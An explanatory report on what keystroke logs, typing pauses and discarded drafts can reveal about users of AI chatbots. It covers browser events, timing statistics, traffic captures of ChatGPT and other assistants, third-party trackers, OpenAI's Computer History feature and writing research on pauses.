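# What Typing Pauses and Discarded Drafts Let an AI Assistant Infer About Users

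## What a chat box can record while someone types

People usually write to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude through a chat box, a text field on a web page or in an app. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, composes the answer. The message a person sends is only the final state of the text field, but software can also record the pauses, corrections and sometimes whole discarded sentences that came before it. Researchers have used such records to study how people compose text, to check who is at the keyboard, and to guess whether a typist is stressed or unsure. How much an assistant could learn about its user from these records depends first on what the record contains and which part of the system receives it.

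A keystroke log is a time-stamped record of every key press and release, including deletions. On a web page, it starts from events, which are notices the browser sends to the page's code when the user does something. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, sets the common rules for these events. Under its *UI Events* (2026), the browser sends a keydown event when a key is pressed and a keyup event when it is released, and both events identify the key. If someone holds a key down, the keydown event repeats and the repeats are marked, so a program can tell one long press on Backspace from several short ones.

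A companion draft, W3C's *Input Events Level 2* (2026), adds separate labels for typed text, pasted text, a deleted character, a deleted word, a cut, an undo and a spell-checker correction. The browser also reports when the text field or window loses focus, for instance because the user has switched to another tab, and when it regains focus. Sending appears as a press of Enter or a click on a button. No event marks an abandoned draft. The log records that the user left the field or closed the page and then nothing more, so whoever analyzes it has to decide how long a user must be inactive before it counts as giving up.

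### From events to timing features

Number the keys in the order in which the typist presses them, and let D(i) be the moment key i goes down and U(i) the moment it comes up. Then:

- dwell time: h(i) = U(i) − D(i)
- inter-key interval: k(i) = D(i+1) − D(i)
- gap between release and next press: g(i) = D(i+1) − U(i)

The inter-key interval is the dwell time plus the gap, k(i) = h(i) + g(i). *Keystroke Dynamics*, a survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), lists six features for every pair of keys: the two dwell times, and the times from press to press, press to release, release to press and release to release. Because a pair of keys yields only four time stamps, three of the six features determine the rest, and a detector given all six has no more information than one given the two dwell times and the gap.

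The gap between releasing one key and pressing the next can be negative, because fast typists often press the next key before letting go of the last one. Typing researchers call this rollover. Terms for these timings vary. *Hylog* (Crotti, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a logging system for Chinese, keeps the name "interkeystroke interval" for the gap and calls the press-to-press time "press latency". The distinction matters when comparing results, because a press-to-press figure mixes the movement of the finger with whatever happened between the two keys.

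A pause is a gap between keystrokes longer than a threshold the researcher chooses, often two seconds. A burst is a stretch of typing that ends in a pause or a revision.

A user might type "is it normal to feel dizzy", wait 6 seconds, delete the last 13 characters, type "to be tired all the time", wait 12 seconds and press Enter. If this person otherwise presses a key every 0.2 seconds and holds each for 0.1 seconds, a few numbers can summarize the log.

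| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 26 letters and spaces + 13 deletions + 24 letters and spaces + Enter | 64 |
| Time from first key to sending | 61 intervals of 0.2 s + 6 s + 12 s | 30.2 s |
| Pauses over 2 s | 6 s and 12 s | 2, or 60% of the time |
| Bursts | before the first pause; after the deletion | 26 and 24 characters |
| Share of typed text deleted | 13 of 50 characters | 26% |
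| Mean inter-key interval | 30.2 s ÷ 63 | 0.48 s |
| Median inter-key interval | middle value of 63 | 0.20 s |
| Typing speed | 64 keys in 30.2 s | 127 keys a minute |

The mean matches no interval that occurred. Two waits among the 63 intervals more than double it and cut the typing speed from 300 keys a minute to 127. Long waits distort averages in real logs too. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), a study of how to fit answers to a user's expertise, reports typing features for one short question about molecular symmetry. Over the whole question, the press-to-press time averages about 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of nearly 15. The average is 0.13 seconds for "the" but over 4 seconds for "Explain", the first word. One long silence near the start produced most of the total, but the average over the whole question does not show where it fell.

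The numbers also don't show why the user waited either time. The user may have been rereading the sentence, or someone may have come to the door. If the log includes events for leaving and returning to the page, it can show that the user was on another tab for part of the 12 seconds.

### The same message in three versions

An app can send its operator very different amounts of this.

| The app sends | What arrives |
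|---|---|
| Final text only | "is it normal to be tired all the time" |
| Final text and a timing summary | The same sentence, with: 30.2 s in all, pauses of 6 s and 12 s, 13 deletions |
| Every state of the draft | 63 successive drafts with their times, among them "is it normal to feel dizzy" |

Only the last version includes the dizziness. The summary shows that the user deleted something, how much they deleted, and how long they hesitated first, but the symptom stays on their device. Even with only the final text, the operator knows how much time passed between sending its previous answer and receiving the new message. That interval is the user's reading, thinking and typing time combined.

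An app that records every state has no need to store 63 complete drafts. Hylog, the system that Crotti and colleagues built, keeps the starting text and after that only the changes, using two functions, one that finds the difference between two texts and one that applies it:

- snapshot(0) = the initial text; snapshot(i) = difference(text(i), text(i−1))
- text(i) = apply(text(i−1), snapshot(i))

In the example, each snapshot records one character added or removed. Anyone with the list can run the second formula forward and read the deleted words, so an operator that collects "only the edits" has collected the draft. Sampling less often changes little. A program that checked the field every half second would miss a typo the user corrected at once, but it would almost certainly record a sentence that stayed on screen for six seconds.

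### Browser, servers, model

Key events occur on the user's device, and the page's code can ignore them, use them locally or send them elsewhere. The W3C draft on events warns that malicious code on a page can learn a person's typos, their typing rate and whether they reconsidered an answer before submitting a form, and can pass all of this to a third party. The code can also come from someone other than the page's owner. Hylog's Chrome plug-in, for example, finds the text fields on the pages a person visits and saves what they type there. Hylog does this for research and with consent, but any browser extension with the same permissions could do it in a chat box without the assistant's operator knowing.

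The page sends data to the company's servers, where it may be stored in a database, added to a count of how many people abandon a draft, or passed to an outside analytics firm. Products differ in how much they send. None of this data reaches the language model automatically. The model receives only the input that other software assembles for it, normally the company's instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message. It can't detect keystrokes or measure the time between them. A company could have all 63 drafts on its servers while the model received none of them and answered only the question about tiredness.

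A model receives typing signals only if somebody writes them into its input, and Park and colleagues show one way to do it. Their software computes twelve numbers for each word: the mean and standard deviation of the dwell time and of four intervals, plus the number of deletions and the typing speed. The prompt explains what each number means, gives ten earlier questions with the right answers, and then presents the user's question with its numbers below it as plain text. The model replies with one of five levels of expertise, from novice to expert, and a second prompt asks for an answer at that level. If a person types a false start and erases it before writing the question, the model receives the rhythm of the erased keys as a separate group, but not the erased words.

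The model guessed somewhat more accurately from summaries than from the raw list of key timings, which was the longest and most detailed input. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.40 of a level with word-by-word summaries, 0.41 with one summary for the whole question, and 0.48 with the raw list. The difference between the two kinds of summary is too small to favour either.

### How to score a detector

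A detector is a program that takes features like these and returns a verdict, such as "stressed" or "novice". Testing it requires labels, which are records of the correct verdict. Labels for states of mind usually come from self-reports or from states that researchers induce. In the expertise study, 40 students rated their familiarity with the topic before sending each of 1,270 questions. Such ratings capture only what people believe about themselves and are willing to admit. To induce stress, a researcher might give participants a hard task with a time limit and label everything they type during it as stressed. Those labels are wrong for anyone the task didn't stress, and a hard task may change how people type for reasons unrelated to stress.

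Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. It means little without the base rate, which is how common the state is among the people being judged, because a program that always gives the most common answer can score well. Of the 1,270 questions, 651 came from people who called themselves novices, so a program that answered "novice" every time would be right in 51% of cases without using any typing data. Its average error would be only 0.95 of a level, compared with 1.16 for the strongest of the earlier methods that Park and colleagues tested and 0.40 for their own system.

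Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Crotti and colleagues' program had to detect each time a typist confirmed a choice of Chinese characters, and they checked it against a recording of the screen. For one typist it raised 305 alarms, of which 300 were real, a precision of 98.4%. It missed one of the 301 confirmations in the recording. A screen recording can show whether a confirmation happened, but no recording can settle in the same way whether someone was anxious, so a stress detector's measured precision can be no more reliable than its labels. Precision also drops when the state is rare, because the cases without it, which produce the false alarms, then far outnumber the cases with it.

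Systems that verify identity from typing use a different pair of measures, which Shadman and colleagues define. The false accept rate is the share of impostors' attempts that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all thresholds, with 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing.

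A detector's score also depends heavily on whose data it already has. In a within-user test, it has labelled examples from the person being tested, while in a cross-user test it has no data from that person. Typing habits differ so much between people that the two tests can give very different scores. Park and colleagues got their best results with ten labelled examples from the same user, and worse results with examples from other people. An assistant with a new user is in the cross-user position, and stays there unless that user keeps supplying labels.

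### Where the record breaks

All of the above assumes one key press for each character, but much text reaches a chat box in other ways. Dictation may send text with no key events, in which case there are no dwell times or inter-key intervals. A paste arrives as one event, whatever its length. Someone who drafts a question in a notes app and copies it across leaves no pauses or deletions in the chat box, even if they rewrote the question five times. Park and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their experiment, which kept their data clean, but their results therefore don't cover pasted messages.

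Autocorrect changes words without a matching keystroke. Browsers label these replacements, so a careful log can separate them from the user's own revisions. Edits by grammar checkers that run as browser extensions are harder to track. According to the W3C draft on input, the browser sends no events of its own when an extension edits the text, so the page is notified only if the extension announces the edit. On phones, a user can type "di" and tap the suggestion "dizzy", producing five letters with three touches, so typing speed there isn't comparable to speed on a desk keyboard. The effect of Backspace also varies, since one press after "café" removes the whole last letter on some systems and only its accent on others.

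The largest gap concerns languages that people type through an input method, a program that turns keystrokes into characters. For Chinese, most people type the sound of a word in Latin letters (pinyin), then choose from a list of matching characters with the space bar or a number key. Browsers have handled this differently, so the same typing could produce different logs. A bug report to WebKit, the engine inside Safari, described keydown events arriving after the text had changed, the reverse of the standard order. In a 2023 discussion of the standard, Dan Clark noted that Chromium and Firefox follow the standard order.

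Crotti and colleagues measured how far an ordinary keystroke log departs from the screen when people type Chinese with an input method. Two volunteers translated a leaflet for a heating pad into Chinese while one program logged their keys and another, Hylog, logged the visible text. For the first volunteer, 24% of the logged events did not match the screen, and for the second, 35%. After Hylog aligned the two records, the figures fell to 2.9% and 9.5%. Two people are too few to give a general error rate, but the input method causes the mismatch, so it will recur with anyone who uses one. The median gap between letters was 80 milliseconds for one volunteer and 64 for the other, but the median gap before confirming a choice from the input method's list was 424 and 513. These longer gaps occur every few characters, and a detector trained on English typists could easily misclassify them as hesitation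 about what to say.

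## What AI products collect before a message is sent

Some AI products send a user's words to a server before the user presses send. The best-documented ones do this to suggest the rest of a sentence. There is less public evidence about the large commercial assistants, and much of it comes from individuals who recorded their own browser traffic. Nearly all of that evidence concerns the text of drafts, not the timing of keystrokes.

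### Suggestions while typing

Autocomplete needs the text a user has typed so far to suggest how to finish it. The program that makes the suggestions could run on the user's device, but large language models usually run on servers, so the text has to be sent there. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people install themselves and connect to a model of their choice, works this way. According to its *Autocomplete* page, the software monitors the chat box and sends the current text to a small "task model" when the user pauses. The model predicts the next words, which appear as ghost text in the box, and the user presses Tab to accept them.

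With this feature on, the user in the earlier example who typed "is it normal to feel dizzy" and then waited six seconds would have sent that sentence to the task model, and deleting it afterwards would not have undone that. The pause only triggers the sending, and the software infers nothing about the user from it.

Operators of autocomplete systems have reasons to collect more than the last few words a user typed. *ChaI-TeA* (2024), a benchmark for autocomplete in chatbots, showed that models can use distant parts of a conversation to suggest better completions. It also treated delay as a key factor, since a suggestion is useless once the user has typed the words. Operators therefore have reason to send text early and to include the conversation. The models were better at producing suggestions than at ranking them, which matters because people can read only a few at a time. An operator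 could improve the ranking by recording which suggestions people accept, which would be a reason to keep drafts as well as process them.

OpenAI has announced two features of this kind. According to the 14 August entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), suggestions in the message box on Android now update "as you type or delete text". The app must therefore react to deletions, but the entry does not specify whether the matching happens on the phone or on a server. On 9 October, OpenAI added predictions to Codex, its coding assistant. After Codex answers, these propose the user's whole next message based on the conversation so far, so they do not need a draft.

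### What people found in their own traffic

Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to see every request a page sends from their own account. In the 2026 essay *I Watched AI Chatbots Watch Me*, a programmer describes storing almost 20,000 of these requests over ten days of normal use of four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Requests | Sessions | Requests per session | Typing-related traffic before sending |
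|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13,304 | 48 | 277 | Autocomplete requests, number not given |
| Grok | 4,741 | 21 | 226 | 271 "keystroke-related transmissions" |
| Claude | 1,264 | 10 | 126 | None of the kind seen elsewhere |
| Gemini | 242 | few | not given | None reported |

The essay doesn't define "keystroke-related transmission" or include copies of the requests. Because the writer describes Grok's traffic as suggestion traffic, these requests probably contained part of the draft, but a request that only reported a key press would also fit the label. The writer also describes 40 Grok conversation titles as "leaked", but found them in their own database of captured requests, which doesn't establish that any other company received them.

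Light use alone probably doesn't explain the result for Claude. Grok averaged about 13 typing-related transmissions a session, and at that rate ten sessions with Claude would have produced about 130. But the writer warns that some features run only for certain users or experiments, so another account might have given a different result.

In *I ran a privacy proxy on my AI traffic*, Bondarchuk concludes that ChatGPT continuously sends the contents of its message box to OpenAI while the user is editing. Bondarchuk wrote Velar, a program that sits between the browser and the internet and replaces secrets with placeholders. During one session, Bondarchuk pasted a script containing an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, into the message box and edited it there for a few minutes. Velar detected a key 30 times before Bondarchuk had finished editing.

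The 30 detections are good evidence that text from an unsent draft left the browser more than once. They are weaker evidence that it was sent "continuously", and Bondarchuk published none of the requests, so readers can't check whether each contained the whole script or only a part. If Velar worked as described, OpenAI received the script with a placeholder in place of the key. Velar also raised nine false alarms by mistaking the Russian word for "tell me" for the name of an organization. The 30 detections are less likely to be errors of that sort, because keys follow fixed patterns that are easier to recognize.

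In a discussion of ChatGPT's bot checks on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a participant who had opened the browser's network inspector reported that the only thing ChatGPT did at each key press was generate a list of autocomplete suggestions. All three observers saw requests during typing, and autocomplete would explain all of those requests. None of the observers published the contents of a request or reported key timings.

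*Peeling Back the Layers*, a Princeton senior thesis (Kitsul, 2026), examined ChatGPT sessions both inside the browser, where every request is readable, and from the network, where the same traffic is encrypted. Each turn of a conversation set off a fixed series of steps: a "prepare" request, the streamed answer, status checks and a "speculative prepare". Traffic for telemetry (data about use that an app sends to its operator or to others) and for bot checks surrounded these steps. The "speculative prepare" suggests that the page gets ready for a message the user has not yet sent, but neither its name nor Kitsul's list of steps proves that draft text reaches OpenAI.

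Kitsul also found that individual turns can be recognized in encrypted traffic from the direction, timing and grouping of packets, so a network operator can tell when someone sent a message without being able to read it. If a page sent a request at every typing pause, the traffic might similarly reveal the timing of those pauses, though Kitsul's finding is about turns, not typing.

Together, the captures make it likely that ChatGPT's web page sent draft text to OpenAI for at least some users in 2026. They are much too few to show how many users were affected, how often this happened, or how long OpenAI kept the text.

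### Bot checks

Chatbot companies also monitor the page before a message is sent because scripts can pose as people and use up expensive computing. One article claimed that ChatGPT won't let visitors type until Cloudflare, a company that filters website traffic, has finished a check. In a Hacker News discussion of the article, a user named MyNameIsNickT, who claimed to work on OpenAI's Integrity team, replied that the checks protect against "bots, scraping, fraud" and other abuse, and help OpenAI keep free and logged-out access open for real users. The user didn't mention keystrokes. Another participant pointed out that the account was brand new, so the reply is weaker evidence than a company document would be.

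Other participants proposed reasons why a check might come before typing. One, who said they had built the first version of Google's equivalent, explained that if people could type before the check had loaded, some genuine visitors would send messages without the signal, so its absence would no longer point to a bot. Another said that "how you type is also part of the signal" but offered no evidence.

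The claim is plausible, because a simple script may fill the box with no key events, or with intervals more regular than any person's. But dictation and pasting can also leave a message without ordinary key timings, so a check that relied on timing alone would stop many real users. Nobody in the discussion showed that OpenAI or Cloudflare collects key timings from ChatGPT.

The article's claim about blocked typing is uncertain. One participant objected that the article proved only that a request happens, not that the message box stays locked until the request is answered. performance.dev's *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (2026), an outside analysis of the page's code, describes a setting that postpones other startup work until the box is usable. The setting is apparently meant to let people type sooner, although the page might still block typing during a check.

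### Analytics and privacy policies

Companies also collect data on how people use the page so they can find faults and compare designs. According to performance.dev, ChatGPT uses Datadog, which monitors how the page performs for real users, and Statsig, which runs experiments by giving different users different versions of a feature. Visitors who haven't logged in also receive a user ID, so experiments and usage limits work without an account.

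In the ten-day capture, telemetry and tracking made up about 29% of ChatGPT's requests and about 36% of Claude's. Claude's page sent far fewer requests in all, so ChatGPT still averaged more telemetry and tracking requests per session, about 80 to Claude's 46. ChatGPT's 1,634 analytics events included link clicks, pastes and changes of focus.

Privacy policies are a poor guide to what a company records, because a policy can permit more than the company does. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew attention in early 2025 because its privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it collected. That wording refers to timing, which no capture described above had detected. The policy shows that DeepSeek reserved the right to collect this data in 2025, but not that it stored key timings or used them. DeepSeek issued a newer policy on 10 February 2026.

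OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* covers personal data that people provide "in the input to our Services", including prompts. That phrase would apply equally to an unsent draft if the page had passed it to OpenAI's servers.

### Code from other companies

Websites commonly load scripts from advertising and analytics firms. These scripts can register for the same key events as the page itself and forward each key press to those firms before the user submits anything.

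Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, measured how often third parties intercept keystrokes on websites. They visited 15,000 sites sampled from the million most popular, using a browser modified to record which scripts installed event listeners, which listeners ran, and what the scripts then transmitted. Third parties had installed listeners that could intercept keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites, and the intercepted information went to a third party's server on at least 3.18%.

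"Every Keystroke You Make," a study by Munir and colleagues, examined whether keystroke interception on websites meets the criteria for wiretapping under US law. It found third-party scripts listening for keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites sampled, and at least 3.18% of sites sending the intercepted information to a third-party server. Only the second figure is direct evidence of collection, because a script may listen for keys just to notice that a visitor is active. That figure is a minimum, and the study notes that trackers have other ways to read what people type. It also found that companies used email addresses typed into forms for marketing, even when the visitor never submitted the form. The sample consisted of websites in general, so neither percentage is an estimate for AI chatbots.

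In *Tracking Conversations*, one of two studies of chatbots specifically, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 chatbots and sent each the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They recorded the traffic in Chrome, decoded it, and searched it for the prompt, the conversation's title and URL, and the user's name and email. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one third party, and 15 shared the conversation's URL or identifier.

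Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn went further and sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits so that a site's owner can replay them. The researchers found DeepSeek sending only a conversation identifier to a third party. This neither supports nor contradicts the wording of DeepSeek's 2025 policy, because they did not search for key timings, and a company can collect those itself without sending them to a third party.

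ChatGPT's traffic shows a limit of such counts. Its page sent data with Datadog and Statsig fields to an address on chatgpt.com, so Jazlan and colleagues classed that traffic as first-party. A browser extension that blocks requests by the recipient's domain could miss these requests.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) examined a larger sample of 42 platforms, made up of 25 general chatbots and 17 platforms for health, law or education. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, the researchers created accounts, accepted the default settings and any cookie requests, and submitted one everyday and one sensitive prompt to most platforms. On general chatbots, the everyday prompt was a question about the weather and the sensitive one was a request for a dentist. The researchers then repeated the actions one by one in a browser that logs what each script does, to find out which action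 caused each transmission.

Twenty-one platforms leaked conversation titles to trackers, and nine leaked the prompts word for word. Titles leak because a chatbot generates one from the user's first question and uses it as the title of the web page, which tracking scripts routinely collect. The tracker therefore receives a summary of what the person asked. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also exposed the user's email address to trackers.

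These chatbot figures cover only prompts that the researchers submitted and titles generated from those prompts, not unsent drafts. Session replay is the most likely way a draft might leak, because a recording of the page could include the message box, depending on how the site has set up its masking. Munir and colleagues describe earlier research in which replay services failed to hide sensitive entries properly, and other work that found such services collecting users' chats on hospital websites. To test whether AI chatbots leak drafts, someone would still need to type a distinctive phrase, delete it, and search the traffic for it.

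### Computer History

OpenAI's most extensive record of typing is Computer History, an opt-in feature it released on 13 August 2026 in the ChatGPT app for Mac. The feature lets ChatGPT and Codex refer to what a person has been doing in other apps and on websites, so that people can resume work without explaining it all again. OpenAI's release notes describe it as a record of "interaction events". It excludes screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input, system audio and private browsing.

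Computer History is off by default and available on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. On Business and Enterprise, an administrator must allow it before anyone can opt in. Users choose which apps and sites to include and can pause recording or delete entries. OpenAI first withheld it from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, then opened it to Pro users there on 20 August. The feature also requires ChatGPT's general memory setting to be on, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

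According to *Dear diary*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, the feature tracks text typed into fields, mouse clicks and switches between apps. It does this through macOS's accessibility functions, which are meant to let aids such as screen readers work with other programs. The record could therefore include a paragraph typed into an email and then deleted, if the user has included the email app.

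The release notes give no retention period, but press reports of OpenAI's documentation do. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that temporary event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers process the events into text summaries. OpenAI says it does not train on the event files and does not keep them after processing unless the law requires it.

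The Mac keeps the summaries longer, storing them as plain-text files until the user deletes them. The user can clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or everything. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* points out that the files are unencrypted, so any program running under the same Mac account could read them.

None of these accounts mentions dwell times or inter-key intervals. The summaries Tarre describes cover which documents and apps a person worked with, and they contain a title, a short text and the names of the apps. Such a log could help ChatGPT find yesterday's planning document, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that the feature is designed to infer whether the person was tired or unsure while writing it.

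### From the servers to the model

Computer History is also the best-documented case in which typing outside the chat box can reach the model that answers. Tarre reports that when ChatGPT uses one of these memories in a chat, the model's input may include the relevant summary and some interaction events. OpenAI may then train on the chat if the user's settings permit it. So although OpenAI promises not to train on the event files, text from the record can still enter training data through a chat.

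Autocomplete may send the draft to a model, but only so the model can continue it. In Open WebUI, the task model does this, and the model that writes the answer receives the message the user finally sends. The ChatGPT captures don't show which program produces the suggestions or whether the answering model ever receives the discarded text.

A participant in the Hacker News discussion wondered whether ChatGPT starts processing messages while users are still typing, because its answers begin so quickly. Another replied that the speed probably comes from prefix caching, in which a server reuses its computation on the earlier part of the conversation. Even if ChatGPT does process drafts early, this need not affect its answers, because the server could discard the work whenever the user changed the text.

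OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* also leaves unclear whether unsent text is used for training. It refers to further training on the conversations people have with ChatGPT, and a deleted sentence is not obviously part of a conversation.

There is even less evidence about timing. Park and colleagues included key timings in a model's input in an experiment, but neither the traffic captures nor OpenAI's documents indicate that ChatGPT does so. An outsider could test whether deleted text affects the answers by typing an unusual word, deleting it and sending an unrelated question, then repeating this many times alongside chats in which the word was never typed. Testing for timing would be harder, because the tester would have to send identical messages typed at different rhythms and distinguish any effect from the ordinary variation between a model's answers.

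## What pauses show about thinking and confusion

Even if a company included key timings in its model's input, the model would still have to interpret each pause. Writing researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by recording students as they write. They interpret a pause by its position, its length and the typing around it. These interpretations are more reliable across thousands of pauses than for a single pause in a chat box.

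### Position, bursts and the two-second rule

Writers pause least often and most briefly inside words, and their pauses become longer and more frequent between words, between sentences and between paragraphs. The usual explanation is that a writer in the middle of a word only has to spell it, while a writer starting a sentence has to decide what to say next and how to begin. A long pause inside a word therefore suggests trouble with spelling, word choice or the keyboard more than it suggests planning.

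*Decoding Chinese Pinyin Keystrokes by Comparing Transcription and Composition Tasks* (2026) found that when people wrote with a Chinese input method, longer pauses within a character and just after confirming one were associated with weaker arguments in the finished text. Typing speed did not predict argument quality.

Researchers also measure the length of bursts, which gives a rough idea of how much text a person can produce without stopping to think. Burst length grows with skill in the language, so short bursts from a chatbot user may mean only that the user is writing in a second language.

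The common two-second threshold for a pause is deliberately high because few people need that long to find the next key. Most pauses above it should therefore reflect thought. Researchers who use the threshold accept that some will come from daydreaming or a ringing phone, and it isn't meant to explain any particular pause.

Even groups of pauses are only loosely linked to thinking. Leijten and Van Waes (2013), in *Keystroke Logging in Writing Research*, describe how hard it is to connect fine-grained keystroke data to the thinking behind it, and recommend combining logs with other methods. Galbraith, Baaijen and colleagues (2019), in *Aligning keystrokes with cognitive processes in writing*, treat this as a problem of alignment, meaning researchers must first match a pause to the activity it belongs to. A pause before a new sentence at the end of the text may last as long as one while fixing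 an old paragraph but have little else in common with it. Conijn, Roeser and van Zaanen (2019), in *Understanding the Keystroke Log*, compared copying with email writing to see which measures change when a task demands more thought, because it was unclear which ones correspond to planning or revision.

### What a fixed threshold gets wrong

A two-second threshold doesn't account for differences in typing speed. Someone who hunts for each key may take more than two seconds to find a rare one, and the log will include that pause even though it has nothing to do with meaning. For someone who normally presses a key every 0.1 seconds, a 1.5-second pause is unusually long, but it falls below the threshold.

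The count of pauses also depends on how the researcher treats the space bar. Suppose a writer waits 1.2 seconds between the last letter of a word and the space, then 1.1 seconds between the space and the next letter. A researcher who adds the two intervals finds a 2.3-second pause between the words, while one who measures them separately finds no pause because neither is long enough to count.

Writers also carry their habits from one task to the next. Dux Speltz measured pausing, revising, rereading and linearity (how steadily a writer works from beginning to end) in 90 writing processes, then sorted the processes into three clusters. Sixteen participants stayed in the same cluster across all their tasks, and the others switched only once. The number of long pauses in a message therefore partly reflects the writer's habits, and an assistant that has no record of how the user usually types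 can't correct for them.

### Replacing the threshold with a mixture

A mixture model avoids a fixed cutoff. It treats the recorded intervals as a blend of several overlapping groups, called components, and estimates each component's typical length, spread and share of the intervals. It then gives the probability that a particular interval came from each component.

Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Heavy-Tailed Keystroke Dynamics with Eye Tracking Reveals Temporal Flexibility*, fitted such a model to 131,718 inter-key intervals from 55 university students in Germany. The students wrote solutions to six physics problems in full sentences, beside a diagram. The researchers excluded the time before the first key and any interval shorter than 0.05 seconds or longer than 100 seconds. Because a few pauses are far longer than the rest, they used the logarithm of each interval, and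 each component of the model is a normal (bell) curve on that scale.

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of an interval in seconds. Each component k has a weight w(k), which is its share of all intervals, and a normal curve N(k) with its own mean and standard deviation. Then:

- height of the whole mixture at x: f(x) = w(1)·N(1)(x) + w(2)·N(2)(x) + w(3)·N(3)(x)
- probability that an interval of that length belongs to component k: w(k)·N(k)(x) ÷ f(x)

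For an interval of exactly two seconds, x is 0.301. The published means are −0.799, −0.322 and 0.228, and the standard deviations are 0.185, 0.244 and 0.510.

| Component | Median | Weight | Distance of 2 s from the mean, in standard deviations | Curve height at 2 s | Weight × height | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.159 s | 0.761 | 5.9 | 0.00000005 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
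| Intermediate | 0.476 s | 0.186 | 2.6 | 0.063 | 0.0117 | 22.5% |
| Long | 1.690 s | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.774 | 0.0403 | 77.5% |

An interval at the conventional threshold therefore has a more than 20% chance of belonging to the intermediate component. At one second the odds roughly reverse, to 78% for intermediate and 22% for long. At six seconds, an interval has a 99.9% chance of being long. The two components are equally likely at 1.47 seconds, where their weighted curves cross.

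By the same numbers, about 96% of the intervals that a two-second rule flagged would belong to the long component, but the rule would miss 56% of that component. Lowering the threshold to 1.47 seconds would raise recall only from 44% to 55% and reduce precision from 96% to 87%. No single threshold separates the components well because they overlap.

These probabilities refer to components, which are statistical groups and not known kinds of thinking. Dinc and colleagues tentatively link the short component to finger movement, the intermediate one to finding words, and the long one to planning and checking, but they say the model can't establish this. They also had to choose the number of components. Four fitted the pooled data better than three, but three fitted better in 315 of 320 fits to one student's work on one problem, so they kept three.

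The long component was also the least stable. For a given student, the standard deviation of its typical length across problems averaged 0.328 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of two, compared with 0.040 for the short component. Some of that variation is estimation error, since long pauses are rare. An assistant could learn a user's ordinary typing rhythm fairly quickly but would need far more text to learn how long that user normally stops to think.

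### Where students looked while they weren't typing

Dinc and colleagues also recorded the students' gaze, 60 times a second, along with the state of the answer box. They sorted the pauses into four groups by length, using boundaries from the mixture model.

| Length of pause | Share of gaze on the answer box | Share of gaze on the diagram | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.36 s | 84% | 3% | 145 ms |
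| 0.36 to 1.47 s | 81% | 6% | 191 ms |
| 1.47 to 16.9 s | 53% | 28% | 229 ms |
| Over 16.9 s | 23% | 51% | 250 ms |

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. The lengthening of fixations is less informative than it looks, because the researchers counted only fixations that fell entirely within a pause, which excluded long fixations from short pauses. The shift from the answer to the diagram doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that people often search for information during long pauses.

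Pauses of two and six seconds both fall in the third group, where students spent about half their looking time on their own text, over a quarter on the diagram, and the rest on the problem text, the instructions and other parts of the screen. Pause length alone therefore could not show whether a student was rereading a sentence or studying the problem. A chatbot user who pauses might similarly be looking at the assistant's previous answer or a document in another window.

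Long pauses were not a reliable sign that a student was struggling. Dinc and colleagues summarized each student's pauses with a tail exponent, a number that is lower when long pauses make up more of the total. Across all six problems, the exponent had no significant correlation with the student's score (r = −0.13). On one problem, students with fewer long pauses tended to do better (r = 0.40). On another, students with more long pauses tended to do better, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

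Students whose exponent varied more from problem to problem did score higher, after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge, typing speed, deletions, amount written and time to the first key. This variation explained a further 11.3 percentage points of the differences in score. This may be because good solvers slow down where they need to. But the measure can be calculated only after a student has finished several problems, and Dinc and colleagues warn that nobody has validated it as a trigger for offering help during a task.

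### Software that names the pause

Some software also gives each pause a psychological label. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text editor that shows writers the history of their own drafts, sorted by what they were apparently doing. The labels come from Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 model of writing, which divides the work into planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing.

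IRIS takes its rules from Zhang, Guo and Liu (2021), in *Using Keystroke Analytics to Understand Cognitive Processes during Writing*, who adapted them from earlier research and applied them to essays from a high-school equivalency exam, about 500 for each of two topics. The rules work in steps:

1. An interval more than ten times as long as the typical interval inside words is a long pause. The keystrokes between two long pauses form a burst.
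2. A burst with no run of three or more deletions is text production.
3. In any other burst, the program examines three intervals at a time. Where all three are deletions it marks local editing, and elsewhere it marks text production.
4. Two or more deletions in a row that remove a punctuation mark are global editing. So is work that follows a jump of more than four characters to another place in the text.

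IRIS treats long pauses as planning, text production as translating, and both kinds of editing as reviewing. Its pause threshold is a multiple of typing speed, so it adapts to slow and fast typists, which partly solves the problem with a fixed two-second threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer the values as a starting point that others can change.

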